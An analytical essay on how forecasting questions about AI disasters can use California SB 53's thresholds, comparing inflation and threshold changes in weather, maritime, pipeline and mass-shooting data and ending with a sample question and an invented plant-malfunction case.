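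Inflation makes SB 53's damage test easier to pass, while its casualty test stays at 51 people. At 3 percent inflation, the implied $20 million per casualty falls to about $15 million in today's money after ten years. If forecasters initially expect as many events to pass on damage alone as on casualties alone, then with an exponent of 0.7, damage would account for 55 percent of these events after ten years and 62 percent after 23. A "yes" would therefore become more likely to reflect high damage than high casualties. SB 1047's annual adjustment would have prevented this shift.

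Inflation only partly affects the Manifold market with a $1 billion threshold. The market counts each death as $10 million in nominal dollars, so 100 deaths always meet the threshold on their own. The same property damage and other losses still count for more as prices rise, but the effect is limited because the market covers only the years to 2030.

### Billion-dollar weather disasters

The best-known data series with a $1 billion threshold is the list of American weather disasters that the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) began publishing in the late 1990s. *Scientific integrity and U.S. “Billion Dollar Disasters”* (Pielke 2024) reports that NOAA at first did not adjust the damage figures for inflation, but began doing so in 2011 after critics called the list misleading. Consumer prices have roughly quadrupled since 1980, so a storm from that year now qualifies if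 it did at least about $250 million of damage in 1980 dollars.

Each year Climate Central, the nonprofit that now maintains the list, restates every loss in current prices and adds several older events whose adjusted losses have passed $1 billion. The years within one edition are comparable with each other, but the real threshold falls from one edition to the next. For the latest year, the threshold is $1 billion in that year's dollars, so a yearly forecasting question about the next count would have a nominal threshold even though the list is adjusted for inflation. Stating the threshold in the prices of a fixed year, such as 2021 on Metaculus, avoids this.

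The count has risen steeply even in constant dollars. Climate Central's *Mid-2026 Update* (2026) gives an average of about three disasters a year in the 1980s and 20 a year from 2016 to 2025. Pielke attributes the upward trend in losses to growth in population and wealth, because there is more property for a hurricane to destroy in Florida today. NOAA's estimate for Hurricane Andrew in 1992 is $58.9 billion in 2023 prices. An estimate that also adjusts for growth in population and wealth is $119.9 billion. The difference is equivalent to growth of about 2.3 percent a year over 31 years, close to an ordinary rate of inflation.

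NOAA names growth in the assets at risk as one cause of the increase, along with greater vulnerability and changes in the frequency of some kinds of extreme weather. In a reply that Revkin published in *NOAA responds to peer reviewed critique*, the list's lead scientist, Adam Smith, wrote that the paper contained several misunderstandings and that NOAA was working to include data on how exposure and vulnerability were changing in different regions.

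Fix (2025) replied more harshly in *Roger Pielke Jr.’s Appallingly Bad Analysis of Billion Dollar Disasters*. Pielke had calculated that the loss per disaster, as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), had fallen by about 80 percent since 1980. Fix argues that the threshold produces this decline. The economy grows faster than consumer prices, so $1 billion in constant dollars is a shrinking share of GDP. The list therefore includes disasters that are increasingly small relative to the economy, which pull the average down. When Fix counted only disasters costing more than 0.008 percent of GDP, or roughly $2.3 billion in 2024, the average loss showed no trend, but the number of disasters per year still rose.

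Fix self-published the essay, and its tone is openly hostile. He concedes that 0.008 percent is an arbitrary cutoff and that rising house prices might explain the growing number of disasters. But his point about the threshold is arithmetic, so it holds whatever caused the increase.

Exposure will probably grow for AI too, since AI systems may control far more property in 2036 than they do now. That growth isn't a reason to raise a question's threshold, because having more property at stake makes a $1 billion loss more likely, and the forecast should rise accordingly. Inflation is different because it raises the dollar total without any more property being lost. Measuring whether AI systems are becoming safer for the amount of work they do requires a rate, such as incidents per million hours of use, rather than an adjusted threshold.

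NOAA stopped updating the list in 2025, when the Trump administration halted the database (Harvey 2026, *Billion-dollar disasters hit near-record in 2025*). Climate Central took it over that July and kept the same method, and Smith continued to work on it. By September 2026, Climate Central's *U.S. Billion-Dollar Weather and Climate Disasters* contained 453 events.

### The Coast Guard's damage thresholds

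The US Coast Guard went more than 30 years without adjusting a dollar threshold. From the early 1980s, the owner or operator of a commercial vessel had to report any accident that caused more than $25,000 in property damage. The Coast Guard had chosen the amount to pick out serious accidents, but as repair prices rose, owners had to report more and more minor ones. In the U.S. Coast Guard's *Marine Casualty Reporting Property Damage Thresholds* (2018), the agency updated the figure using the consumer price index for 1980 and 2016:

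$25,000 × 240.007 / 82.408 ≈ $72,800

It rounded this to $75,000 after a commenter asked for a more memorable number. It also doubled the threshold for a "serious marine incident", which triggers drug and alcohol tests for the crew, from $100,000 to $200,000.

Tripling the basic threshold made little difference to the number of reports. Vessel operators filed an average of 5,967 reports a year from 2012 to 2014. Only 316 of these, or 5.3 percent, involved nothing but property damage between the old and new thresholds. Operators must report deaths, groundings, injuries beyond first aid and loss of steering regardless of the cost of any damage, so most accidents qualified for another reason.

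Something similar could happen under SB 53. If most AI disasters that do $1 billion in damage also kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, inflation will hardly change how often the answer is yes. But a cyberattack that hurts nobody can meet the threshold only through damage, so inflation has its full effect on whether such an attack counts.

Thirty-seven commenters asked the Coast Guard to adjust the thresholds for inflation automatically. The agency declined because one year's inflation might be too small to matter, and frequent changes could confuse people about what to report and force companies to keep revising their training materials. It promised instead to review the amounts every five years.

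Fixed offshore oil and gas platforms came under a separate rule, which kept its $25,000 threshold from 1982 until July 2026. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Marine Casualty Reporting on the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026) then raised it to $75,000, the 2018 figure. That figure was already out of date, since the same calculation with 2024 prices gives about $95,000. One commenter wanted to keep $25,000 for continuity. The Coast Guard replied that inflation had made the old amount a poorer indicator of an accident's severity, and that keeping it would leave the two sets of rules inconsistent.

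### Reasons not to adjust

The Coast Guard preferred a slightly outdated figure because it matched the agency's other rules. A question writer who copies SB 53 has a similar reason not to adjust the $1 billion threshold for inflation. If the question uses constant 2026 dollars and inflation runs at 3 percent, an event in 2036 will need to cause $1.34 billion in damage to count. An event that caused $1.1 billion would meet the law's damage threshold but not the question's. With a power-law tail exponent of 0.7, about 19 percent of events above $1 billion would fall between the two thresholds.

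The nominal question is the right one for an official who wants to know how likely an event above the law's dollar figure is. As prices rise, smaller disasters meet SB 53's threshold, and a forecast about the law should reflect that.

Adjusting a threshold for inflation also requires choosing a price index. SB 1047 used California's consumer price index, and the Coast Guard used the national one. The Passenger Vessel Association, a trade group, doubted that consumer prices were the right measure of ship repair costs, which depend on things like overtime and the season. It couldn't identify a better index, and the Coast Guard agreed that none was a perfect fit. An AI disaster might destroy servers or power lines, whose prices may not change at the same rate as rents and groceries.

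But even an imperfect index is usually better than none for comparing forecasts over time. Two indexes that differ by half a percentage point a year will be about 5 percent apart after ten years, while 3 percent inflation raises prices by 34 percent over the same period. Using the same index throughout is more important than which index is used. Fix accuses Pielke of distorting his trend by combining losses and GDP that had been adjusted with different indexes.

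Constant dollars also make a question harder to resolve. News reports normally give damage in current dollars, so whoever resolves the question must first convert the total. The Coast Guard used annual averages because prices in a single month can be unusual, but the average for a year isn't available until the following January. If a question used the average for the year of the event, a disaster in March could leave it unresolved for ten months. The delay would matter only for damage close to the threshold, since a $5 billion loss would exceed the threshold with any plausible index.

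### When erosion exceeds the error in damage estimates

Adjusting for a few percent of inflation achieves little if the damage isn't known to within 50 percent. Pielke compares the list's estimates for nine hurricanes with those of NOAA's own National Hurricane Center, all in 2023 prices. The list's estimates range from 86 to 209 percent of the Center's, with a median of 145 percent. For Hurricane Idalia in 2023, the list gave $3.6 billion when official insured losses were about $310 million. The Center's traditional method of doubling insured losses would have given about $620 million, so whether the storm passed $1 billion depends on the method.

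If two estimates differ by a factor F, inflation takes this long to change a threshold's real value by as much:

t = ln F / ln(1 + i)

| Uncertainty in weather losses | Size | Equivalent years of 3% inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Average underestimate that a review found in NOAA's earlier method | 10 to 15% | 3 to 5 |
| Median difference for the nine hurricanes | 45% | 13 |
| Largest difference for the nine hurricanes | 109% | 25 |

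At this rate, inflation erodes the threshold by at most 14 percent over a single question lasting five years or less. That is well within the usual disagreement about the size of a large loss, so a writer can leave the amount in nominal dollars without doing much harm. After about 13 years, the effect of inflation is as large as the typical disagreement between the two hurricane estimates. It may take longer to match the disagreement about AI incidents, because damage to data and software is probably harder to value than damage to houses.

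A question series should adjust its threshold for inflation sooner. Inflation nearly always lowers the real threshold, and its effect accumulates, whereas errors in damage estimates can go in either direction, so they partly cancel out over many events and don't necessarily grow over time. Over ten years, inflation raises the expected number of events by 23 percent, which is enough to be mistaken for a real trend, even though the damage from any one event may be much more uncertain than that.

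These periods depend on inflation staying near 3 percent. At 5 percent, inflation would erode the threshold by as much as the median hurricane difference in less than eight years. Between 2021 and 2024, American consumer prices rose by 16 percent, a rise that would take five years at 3 percent.

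## What happens to an older question series when the threshold changes?

Adopting a new threshold changes a question more suddenly than inflation does. The Metaculus question on AI malfunctions uses 100 deaths or $1 billion in 2021 dollars. If new questions use SB 53's figures instead, the older and newer forecasts will concern different kinds of disaster, so readers won't be able to compare them directly.

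If the threshold and the other rules stay the same, a rise in the forecast means either that the forecasters have become more worried or that people who are more worried have joined them.

A fixed threshold also lets forecasters build a track record. Someone whose forecasts average 5 percent across 20 yearly questions should see about one resolve yes. If the question writer changes the threshold halfway through, each definition has only ten results, which are even weaker evidence of who forecasts rare events well.

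### Converting a forecast to SB 53's casualty test

Suppose again that forecasters give a 10 percent chance of an AI incident with at least 100 deaths, this time in the next five years. With a tail exponent of 1, lowering the threshold to 50 deaths doubles the expected number of incidents from 0.105 to 0.211, so the exceedance formula gives a 19 percent chance of at least one. SB 53's casualty test also includes serious injuries, and adjusting for them takes two more steps.

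1. Count the injuries. If every incident seriously injures three people for each one it kills, an incident with 50 casualties has 12.5 deaths and 37.5 injuries.
2. Lower the count to 12.5 deaths, an eighth of the original 100. The expected number becomes 0.105 × 8 ≈ 0.843, and the probability is 1 − e^(−0.843) ≈ 57 percent.

SB 53 requires 51 casualties, which makes the result 56 percent. Lowering the threshold from 100 to 50 doubles the expected number of incidents, but counting casualties instead of deaths quadruples it.

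This calculation assumes that incidents happen independently, that the power law holds down to 12.5 deaths, and that every incident has the same ratio of injuries to deaths. It also assumes that both questions have the same rules on AI and causation, and it ignores incidents that qualify only through damage. The table shows how the answer varies with the exponent and the injury ratio.

| Serious injuries per death | Deaths among 50 casualties | a = 0.7 | a = 1 | a = 1.4 |
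|---|---|---|---|---|
| None counted | 50 | 16% | 19% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 33 | 20% | 27% | 39% |
| 1 | 25 | 24% | 34% | 52% |
| 3 | 12.5 | 36% | 57% | 86% |

Data on American mass shootings show how uncertain the injury ratio is. In a Rockefeller Institute comparison of databases for 2023, the one run by USA Today, the Associated Press and Northeastern University includes only shootings with at least four deaths. Its average shooting killed 5.2 people and injured 2.4, or about half an injury per death. The Gun Violence Archive includes shootings in which at least four people are shot, whether or not they die. Its average shooting killed 1.1 people and injured 4.1, or nearly four injuries per death. Like the archive, SB 53 counts the dead and injured together, which makes three injuries per death plausible. But the archive includes minor gunshot wounds, and the ratio might be quite different for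 an engineered pathogen or a hospital dosing error.

A reader who missed the change of threshold could get the direction of a trend wrong. Suppose forecasters become less worried, and their probability of an incident with 100 deaths falls from 10 to 8 percent. With three injuries per death and an exponent of 1, the same forecasters should give 49 percent on a new question about 50 casualties. A reader who compared the old 10 percent with the new 49 percent would think they had become much more worried.

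The conversion doesn't work on the actual Metaculus forecast of 80 percent, because that forecast covers damage as well as deaths. Lowering the death threshold doesn't affect incidents that qualify through damage, and the published forecast doesn't show how many such incidents forecasters expect.

### Differences that no formula bridges

The exceedance formula can adjust for the size of an incident but not for its cause. If a terrorist group kills 200 people with a nerve agent that a frontier model helped it make, the incident could meet SB 53's definition. It would not count on Metaculus, because the model followed human orders and didn't malfunction. Forecasters could add the expected number of such attacks to the old forecast, but they would have to estimate that number separately, because the old forecast contains no information about misuse.

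If the only change were from 100 deaths to more than 50 casualties, a forecaster's probability for the new question should be at least as high as for the old one, since any incident with 100 deaths has more than 50 casualties. This may not hold if the rules about cause also differ. For example, a malfunction in a small medical model that killed 120 patients would count on Metaculus but not under SB 53's full definition. A forecaster who mainly feared accidents of this kind could reasonably give the new question a lower probability.

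The damage tests have the same problem. A price index can convert 2021 dollars into current ones but not economic loss into property damage. Almost all the loss from a fire at a data center might be property damage, while a two-day failure of a payment network might destroy no property. The right conversion rate depends on which kind of disaster forecasters expect, so it will change if their expectations change.

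### Mass killings: three deaths or four

Researchers who study mass shootings have faced a similar change. According to the Congressional Research Service's *How to Define Mass Shootings* (2024), in the 1980s the FBI began defining mass murder as the killing of four or more people in one event. In January 2013, after the school shooting in Newtown, Connecticut, the *Investigative Assistance for Violent Crimes Act of 2012* (2013) defined "mass killings" as three or more killings in a single incident. Congress limited this definition to one provision, where it helped determine when federal agents could assist state and local police.

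The magazine Mother Jones lowered the threshold for its database of mass shootings from four deaths to three to match the law. The Washington Post, the Associated Press, USA Today and the campaign group Everytown for Gun Safety use four. Most researchers have not adopted three either. The National Institute of Justice's *Advancing Mass Shooting Research to Inform Practice* analyzes 44 studies, of which 48 percent required four deaths in a public place and only 9 percent used three. The legal figure therefore added a second threshold without replacing the first.

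*Describing a "mass shooting"* (Booty, O'Dwyer and colleagues, 2019) shows how the death threshold affects the counts. Mother Jones listed 11 mass shootings in 2017. Only five remained when the researchers required at least four deaths, because the other six had killed three people each. Lowering the threshold from four deaths to three thus more than doubled the number of shootings but raised the number of deaths by only 18 percent, from 99 to 117. A power law with an exponent of 1 would have predicted a one-third increase in the number of shootings, though 11 incidents in one year are too few to estimate an exponent.

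Counting injuries had a much larger effect. The Gun Violence Archive recorded 346 shootings in 2017 with at least four people shot and 24 with at least four killed, a 14-fold difference. Its 2017 data have about five people shot for every death, so the method used above, with a fixed injury ratio and an exponent of 1, would have predicted a fivefold difference. One reason for the gap is that many shootings injure several people and kill nobody, which a fixed ratio can't represent. The estimate of 57 percent for AI incidents may be too low for the same reason, but the shootings data can't be used to correct that estimate because a threshold of four is far below 50.

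The databases give different counts even with the same threshold. When Booty and colleagues applied a threshold of four deaths to all of them, the counts for 2017 ranged from five in Mother Jones to 24 in the Gun Violence Archive. Everytown had 18 shootings and the FBI's homicide data had 22, but only ten appeared in both. Everytown includes killings at home and gang violence, while Mother Jones counts only indiscriminate attacks in public places. The sources also contain errors and gaps. The FBI data list seven deaths for a shooting in Jonesboro, Arkansas, but a news report gives one death and six injuries. The FBI data also omit two Florida shootings, probably because few police agencies there send in reports.

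These differences can affect the count more than the threshold does. According to the Rockefeller Institute, Mother Jones counted 12 shootings in 2023 with a threshold of three deaths, while the USA Today database counted 39 despite its higher threshold of four.

Mother Jones' database records the number of deaths in each shooting, so researchers can compare the years before and after its 2013 threshold change by leaving out shootings with exactly three deaths. Lowering the threshold for past years is harder, because someone has to find incidents that nobody recorded at the time. The Congressional Research Service reports that supporters of a four-death threshold similarly argue that a lower threshold brings in many more incidents, so historical research is more likely to miss some.

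Moving from the Metaculus figures to SB 53's is the harder kind of change, because a "no" on the older question won't show whether an AI incident caused 60 casualties in the meantime. Someone would have to search old news reports to find out.

### Pipeline damage in 1984 dollars

The federal Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) kept a series consistent by raising its reporting threshold in line with inflation. From 1984, companies had to report any gas pipeline release that caused at least $50,000 in property damage. PHMSA's *Gas Pipeline Regulatory Reform* (2021) raised the amount to $122,000, the equivalent of $50,000 after inflation from 1984 to 2019, and provided for annual updates.

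The Pipeline Safety Trust, an advocacy group, objected that piecemeal changes would "disrupt and frustrate trend analyses" and that the public might mistake a fall in reports for an improvement in safety. An association of state pipeline inspectors warned that the old data might distort statistics for several years and asked the agency to study how to reconcile old and new data. Southwest, a gas company, had checked its reports since 2010 that qualified only because damage passed $50,000, and found that just 9 percent would meet the new threshold.

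PHMSA replied that the fixed threshold had itself been distorting trends, since its real value fell every year. The agency already used a separate series of "significant incidents" for trend analysis, which includes any incident that killed or hospitalized someone or cost at least $50,000 in 1984 dollars. PHMSA had created this measure because inflation and rising gas prices were pushing up the number of reports.

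The significant-incident series could continue after the change because the new reporting threshold was about equal to the series' own threshold of $50,000 in 1984 dollars. Most of the incidents that companies stopped reporting were already too small for the series. TC Energy, a pipeline company, had asked for a threshold of $250,000, which would have removed incidents with damage between $122,000 and $250,000 from both the reports and the series. PHMSA rejected the proposal, partly because such a large change would make trends harder to track.

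An earlier change affected the two kinds of series differently. In 2002, the agency lowered the reporting threshold for spills from liquid pipelines from 50 barrels (2,100 gallons) to 5 gallons, according to PHMSA's *Pipeline Facility Incident Report Criteria History* (2021). The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Hazardous Liquid and Natural Gas Pipeline Safety and Property Damage Data* warns against comparing accident data from 2002 onward with earlier years, and PHMSA's *National Pipeline Performance Measures* says that rule changes caused "large shifts in the trend line" for all reported incidents. The significant-incident series kept the 50-barrel criterion for most liquids, and its count for liquid pipelines stayed well within its usual range, going from 108 in 2001 to 133 in 2002 and 120 in 2003.

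Other researchers have used the consistent series for periods that span the 2021 change. *Gas Pipeline Safety*, by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports an average of 61 significant incidents a year on onshore gas transmission pipelines from 2010 to 2022.

The series can still miss incidents that belong in it. In 2010, PHMSA stopped counting the value of escaped gas toward the $50,000 reporting threshold, which made the threshold harder to meet without changing the dollar figure. The significant-incident series does count lost gas. If a pipeline leak in 2021 lost $6,000 of gas and caused $118,000 in other damage, the company might therefore not have had to report it, even though it belongs in the series.

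The choice of price index can have a similar effect. In 2021 PHMSA announced that it would switch the series to consumer prices, the index used for the new reporting threshold, but its *Pipeline Incident Flagged Files* still describes an adjustment based on prices across the whole economy, which have risen more slowly than consumer prices since 1984. If PHMSA still uses the older index, $50,000 in 1984 dollars is less than the current reporting threshold, and the series will miss some incidents that fall between the two amounts.

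The dispute resumed in April 2026, when the agency proposed raising the damage threshold for liquid pipelines from $50,000 to $149,700. The Pipeline Safety Trust and the Environmental Defense Fund had again raised concerns about trend analysis. But PHMSA's *Property Damage Definition for Reporting Incidents on Gas Pipelines* (2026) estimates that only about five of more than 370 reports a year would no longer be required, because nearly all the others also involve a fire, a serious injury or a spill large enough to require a report.

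### Splicing the old and new forecasts

Someone who wants to join two series with different thresholds can run both for a while, estimate the ratio between them and use it to convert the older figures. This is called splicing. For forecasts, the ratio should compare expected numbers of incidents, since probabilities can't rise above 100 percent. If the ratio is R, and we assume again that incidents are independent, the conversion is:

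new forecast = 1 − (1 − old forecast)^R

For example, suppose that on the same day forecasters give 10 percent to the older question and 24 percent to one based on SB 53. These correspond to 0.105 and 0.274 expected incidents, so R is about 2.6. If the older question stood at 6 percent three years earlier, the equivalent forecast on the new definition is 1 − 0.94^2.6 ≈ 15 percent. The forecast has therefore risen from about 15 to 24 percent, rather than from 6 to 24.

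Estimating the ratio from actual AI disasters would take centuries. If n incidents pass the lower threshold during the overlap, the estimate will typically be wrong by a proportion of about

√((R − 1) / n)

When R is 2, we need 25 incidents to bring this error down to 20 percent. Significant pipeline incidents averaged 287 a year from 1988 to 2007, so about a month of overlap would be enough. The Mother Jones data would need a little over two years of overlap at the 2017 rate. But the forecasters in the earlier example expect only 0.211 incidents with at least 50 deaths every five years, so it would take almost 600 years to observe 25. When R is 8, as in the conversion from 100 deaths to 50 casualties, we need 175 incidents for the same accuracy, which would take more than 1,000 years.

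Parallel forecasts are much quicker to collect. If 50 people answer both questions on the same day, each person's two answers give a ratio. If these ratios typically differ from the group's average by a factor of two, the average from 50 people would estimate what similar forecasters believe to within about 10 percent. Because people answer the full wording of both questions, their ratios also reflect misuse and lost business income, which the exceedance formula can't account for.

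The ratio measures beliefs about AI disasters, not how often they happen, so it can link two sets of forecasts but not two track records. If the older question resolves no, we can't infer how a question based on SB 53 would have resolved, so forecasters' scores on the two definitions have to stay separate.

It is important to ask the same people both questions. For the two existing Metaculus questions, with thresholds of 100 and 1,000 deaths, the early medians of 75 and 25 percent imply that R is 4.8, while the means of 64 and 30.5 percent imply 2.8. Far more people answered the first question than the second, so we can't tell how much of either ratio comes from the thresholds and how much from the difference in who answered.

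A drawback of asking both questions together is that people will probably pay more attention to the difference between 100 deaths and 50 casualties than earlier forecasters did, most of whom saw only one threshold. Half the group could answer the older question alone first, to show whether seeing the second threshold changes their answer.

A single day's overlap also can't show whether the ratio is stable. If forecasters come to expect more deliberate misuse of AI, the SB 53 forecast will rise while the malfunction forecast doesn't change, and the previous year's ratio will no longer apply. Asking both questions every few months for at least a year would reveal such a change. The Metaculus question covers events up to the end of 2031, so there is time for a longer overlap. If R moved from 2.6 to 4 during the overlap, publishing two separate series would be better than joining them with an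 average.

Anyone who does join the old and new series should mark the date of the change, give the ratio used for conversion, and keep the original forecasts alongside the converted ones so that readers who distrust the conversion can go back to them. PHMSA does much the same with its pipeline data, which give both the damage reported at the time and its value in recent prices for each incident.

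## How can a question use the legal figure and limit the costs?

The remedies work best if the writer applies them before forecasting starts. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* strongly discourage changes to an open question, since a change can affect details that forecasters have already relied on. Adding a few lines to the original criteria takes an afternoon, much less than the months of parallel forecasts needed to splice two series together later.

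### Writing the number into the question

The simplest protection is to write "more than 50 people" and "more than $1 billion" into the question, with the date of the law they come from. If the question referred only to "the figure in California law", its threshold would change whenever the legislature amended it, and forecasters would have to predict amendments as well as disasters. Legislators already halved the casualty figure while SB 53 was still a bill. Another halving, to 25 casualties, could raise a 10 percent forecast to nearly 20 percent.

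A reference to the act can also cause trouble without an amendment. Under a clause in the AGORA text, the act does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, so the figure could remain in the act without legal force. The act also defines catastrophic risk twice, with the same figures. One definition covers frontier models, and the other, in the whistleblower rules, covers foundation models, a wider class with no minimum computing power. The phrase "as SB 53 defines it" is therefore ambiguous about which models count.

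Metaculus has a similar rule for questions that depend on other Metaculus questions. In its checklist for moderators, it prefers that writers repeat the criteria instead of linking to them, because a link hides details and people who reread the terms may notice ambiguities.

On Manifold, a repeal could force a market's creator to improvise criteria after people have placed bets. Manifold's *Guidance for running a market* says creators should clarify criteria that events have made unworkable. Only moderators and staff can cancel a market, and Manifold tells creators not to rely on their doing so.

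A fixed number may stop matching the law. If California lowered its casualty figure to 25 in 2029, a question that still used 50 would be less useful to officials. The writer could open a second question at 25 and leave the first unchanged.

### Separate answers for casualties and damage

A single yes-or-no question about SB 53's figures doesn't show whether forecasters expect deaths and injuries or financial losses. Asking about the two tests separately does, and a third forecast for "either" preserves the connection with the law. The three are related by

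P(either) = P(casualties) + P(damage) − P(both)

If forecasters give 6 percent for casualties, 9 percent for damage and 12 percent for either, their forecasts imply a 3 percent chance that both tests are met during the period, perhaps by different incidents. Without the third forecast, a reader would know only that the chance of either lies between 9 and 15 percent. Asking all three questions takes extra work, since forecasters have to enter three numbers and someone has to resolve each question.

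A writer can also publish the damage question in both nominal and constant dollars. In its checklist, Metaculus generally prefers inflation indexing for questions that resolve ten or more years ahead. For shorter questions, a second version adds little. If the forecast on a five-year question in nominal dollars is 10 percent, the forecast on a version in the dollars of its opening date should be about 9.5 percent, assuming 3 percent inflation and an exponent of 0.7. For a 20-year question, it should be about 8.3 percent. The writer can therefore keep a five-year question in nominal dollars and report the inflation-adjusted damage when it resolves.

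### Threshold ladders

A threshold ladder is a set of questions that differ only in their threshold. It can include both the legal figure and the older threshold of 100 deaths, and it gives several points on the exceedance curve instead of one.

It also provides a logical check. Any disaster that kills 10,000 people also kills at least 1,000, so a forecaster who gives the higher threshold a greater probability is being inconsistent.

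One Manifold ladder on AI disasters before 2029 failed this check. At one point, the market for 10,000 deaths stood at 56 percent while the one for 1,000 deaths stood at 55 percent. A trader could have bought a Yes share on 1,000 deaths for 55 cents of play money and a No share on 10,000 deaths for 44 cents. Together, the shares would have cost 99 cents and paid out at least 100 cents whatever happened, or 200 cents if the worst disaster killed between 1,000 and 9,999 people.

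Nobody had corrected the prices, probably because few people were looking. Each of the two markets had fewer than 15 traders, and a guaranteed profit of 1 percent is a small reward for tying up play money until 2029. The only market in the ladder with more traders was the one for 100,000 deaths, which had 28.

The problem is also larger than the contradiction of one percentage point suggests. Even with an exponent of 0.55, the lowest of the published estimates for other disasters, a probability of 56 percent for 10,000 deaths would imply about 95 percent for 1,000. A check for logical consistency can miss very odd forecasts because it only rules out impossible ones.

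The same creator's ladder for 2040, which includes Manifold's *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?*, passes at every step. Subtracting each probability from the one for the next lower threshold gives the implied chance that the largest disaster's death toll falls between the two.

| Deaths | At least this many | Between this threshold and the next |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78% | 18% |
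| 1,000 | 60% | 24% |
| 10,000 | 36% | 7% |
| 100,000 | 29% | 4% |
| 1 million | 25% | 7% |
| 10 million | 18% | 2% |
| 100 million | 16% | 9% |
| 1 billion | 7% | 7% |

There is no obvious reason why a disaster that kills 100 million to a billion people would be over four times as likely as one that kills 10 to 100 million. The market for 10 million deaths had nine traders, so one person's bet may explain the dip.

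In *scrooge mcduck's shortform*, scrooge mcduck created a ladder of markets with rising death thresholds to show how the probability changes with the death toll. The creator argues that markets on human extinction measure AI risk poorly because nobody who bets on yes can collect. Lower thresholds reduce that problem, but a ladder repeats any gap in the criteria at every step. A trader asked whether a pandemic would count if a laboratory had used AI to design the pathogen. The creator had not decided, and the answer could affect all the markets up to 10 million deaths or beyond.

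Putting every threshold on one page should reduce the loss of attention. The Metaculus question group *Will a rogue Artificial Intelligence system, acting autonomously*, a draft awaiting moderators' approval, did this for five thresholds between 100 and 1 million deaths by 2050. However, it listed 1,000 between 100,000 and 10,000, which makes contradictory forecasts harder to spot.

If the same people answer every step, the published forecasts will also stay in order. Metaculus publishes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, and if each person's probability falls as the threshold rises, so does the median. The sum of the casualty and damage forecasts is less reliable as a check. Imagine three forecasters:

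| Forecaster | Casualties | Damage | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| B | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| C | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 10% |

All three are consistent, yet the median for "either" is five times the sum of the other two medians.

A ladder on Metaculus also has a practical upper limit, because the site doesn't accept probabilities below 0.1 percent. A forecaster who puts the chance at 0.05 percent for one threshold and 0.005 percent for the next has to enter 0.1 percent for both.

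### Asking for the size of the largest incident

A writer can ask how many people the worst AI incident of the period will kill or seriously injure, instead of choosing thresholds. Each forecaster gives a probability distribution, from which a reader can calculate the chance of more than 50 casualties, more than 100 or any other number. These probabilities are consistent with one another because they come from the same distribution, and a count of 49 rather than 51 hardly changes anyone's score.

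Questions that ask for a number are harder to answer. The guidelines on Metaculus recommend a range that covers most possible outcomes but is no wider than necessary, and AI incidents could plausibly cause anywhere from zero to billions of casualties. On a linear scale from 0 to 10,000, the interval from 50 to 100 takes up only half a percent of the range. A logarithmic scale gives small incidents more room but can't include zero, which may be the most likely answer. SB 53's alternative tests for casualties and dollar damage also need separate questions because they use different units.

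A question can compromise by asking how large the harm will be and offering bands as answers. The Manifold version of Carlini's question does this, and its lowest band, up to 100 deaths or $100 million, had a probability of 64 percent. The market displayed an expected value of 142,000 deaths or $142 billion, but over 95 percent of that came from the top band, which has no upper limit and had a probability of 5 percent. Readers should therefore use the band probabilities and ignore the expected value. The lowest band also extends past 50, so a question needs an additional boundary at 50 to give the probability for SB 53's casualty test.

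### A specimen question

The example question below combines several of these remedies. It puts four answers on one page, and each resolves yes or no. Metaculus can host them as a question group, and Manifold can host them as a multiple-choice market with independent answers.

Ordinary words need definitions too. *types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether a restaurant would regularly sell a cultured-meat dish for less than $100 by the end of 2021. Near the deadline, the meanings of "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" were unclear, and the two sides needed an arbiter.

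| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Question | Will a single incident that an AI system causes, beginning between January 1, 2027 and December 31, 2031 (UTC), do this much harm anywhere in the world? |
| Answers | (A) More than 50 people killed or seriously injured. (B) More than $1 billion in property damage or loss. (C) Either A or B. (D) At least 100 people killed. |
| Purpose | To forecast harm of the size named in California's SB 53, as enacted on September 29, 2025. Nobody needs to have broken that law. |
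| AI and cause | Count any machine-learning system, whatever its size. It causes the incident if the harm would probably have stayed below the threshold without its actions or output. Malfunction, misuse and loss of control all count. Harm that a state's armed forces intended does not. |
| Casualties | Count everyone who dies from the incident, and everyone whom a hospital admits for at least one night to treat an injury or illness from it. Count each person once. |
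| Damage | Count the cost of repairing or replacing buildings, goods, equipment, data and software, plus stolen money that its owners have not recovered. Leave out lost business income, medical bills, fines and falls in share prices. |
| Single incident | Add together harm from one malfunction, attack or release, even in several places, if the harmful acts fall within the same 72 hours. Deaths and costs may follow later. |
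| Price basis | Use nominal US dollars. Convert other currencies at the rate on the day the incident begins. On resolution, also state the damage in 2026 dollars. |
| Sources | Use, in this order: a government agency or official inquiry; the hospitals (for casualties) or an insurance-loss firm (for damage); two news organizations with independent reporting. Move down only if the higher source gives no usable figure. |
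| Ranges and revisions | Use the latest figure published within 12 months of the start of the incident. Take the midpoint of a range. Ignore later revisions. Resolve yes early if the lowest official estimate already passes. If no source shows enough harm, resolve no. |
| Changes to the law | If California amends or repeals SB 53, or federal law overrides it, keep the same thresholds and leave the question open. |
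| Who decides | Metaculus administrators, or the market's creator on Manifold. |

The purpose row follows a principle in *systematizing epistemics principles for resolving forecasts*, that intent should guide a resolution when ambiguity remains. The specimen's period ends on the same date as that of the existing Metaculus question on AI malfunctions, and answer D uses that question's death threshold. But the specimen also covers misuse, and its answer D leaves out economic damage.

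Several of the choices are debatable. Hospital admissions are easy to count, but the rule includes someone kept overnight as a precaution and leaves out someone who loses a finger and goes home the same day. SB 53 doesn't define "single incident", so the 72-hour window is taken from the three-day limit in Carlini's question. That window could combine coordinated attacks that a court would treat separately.

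Causation is likely to be the hardest part to settle. Metaculus normally rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, although it makes exceptions for important ones. Fifteen minutes should be enough if no AI incident comes close to the thresholds, but a disputed failure at a hospital could take days. Metaculus's guidelines also discourage questions that could reward harmful acts, unless they serve a clear public interest, as questions on this subject probably do.

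### Two invented incidents

In March 2029, an AI system running a chemical plant opens the wrong valves and releases a toxic gas. The government reports 140 deaths, 300 other people admitted to hospital and $400 million in damage to the plant. Investigators find that the valves would have stayed shut without the system's command. The 440 casualties are enough for A, and therefore for C, and the deaths are enough for D. B stays open, because a larger loss could still occur before 2032.

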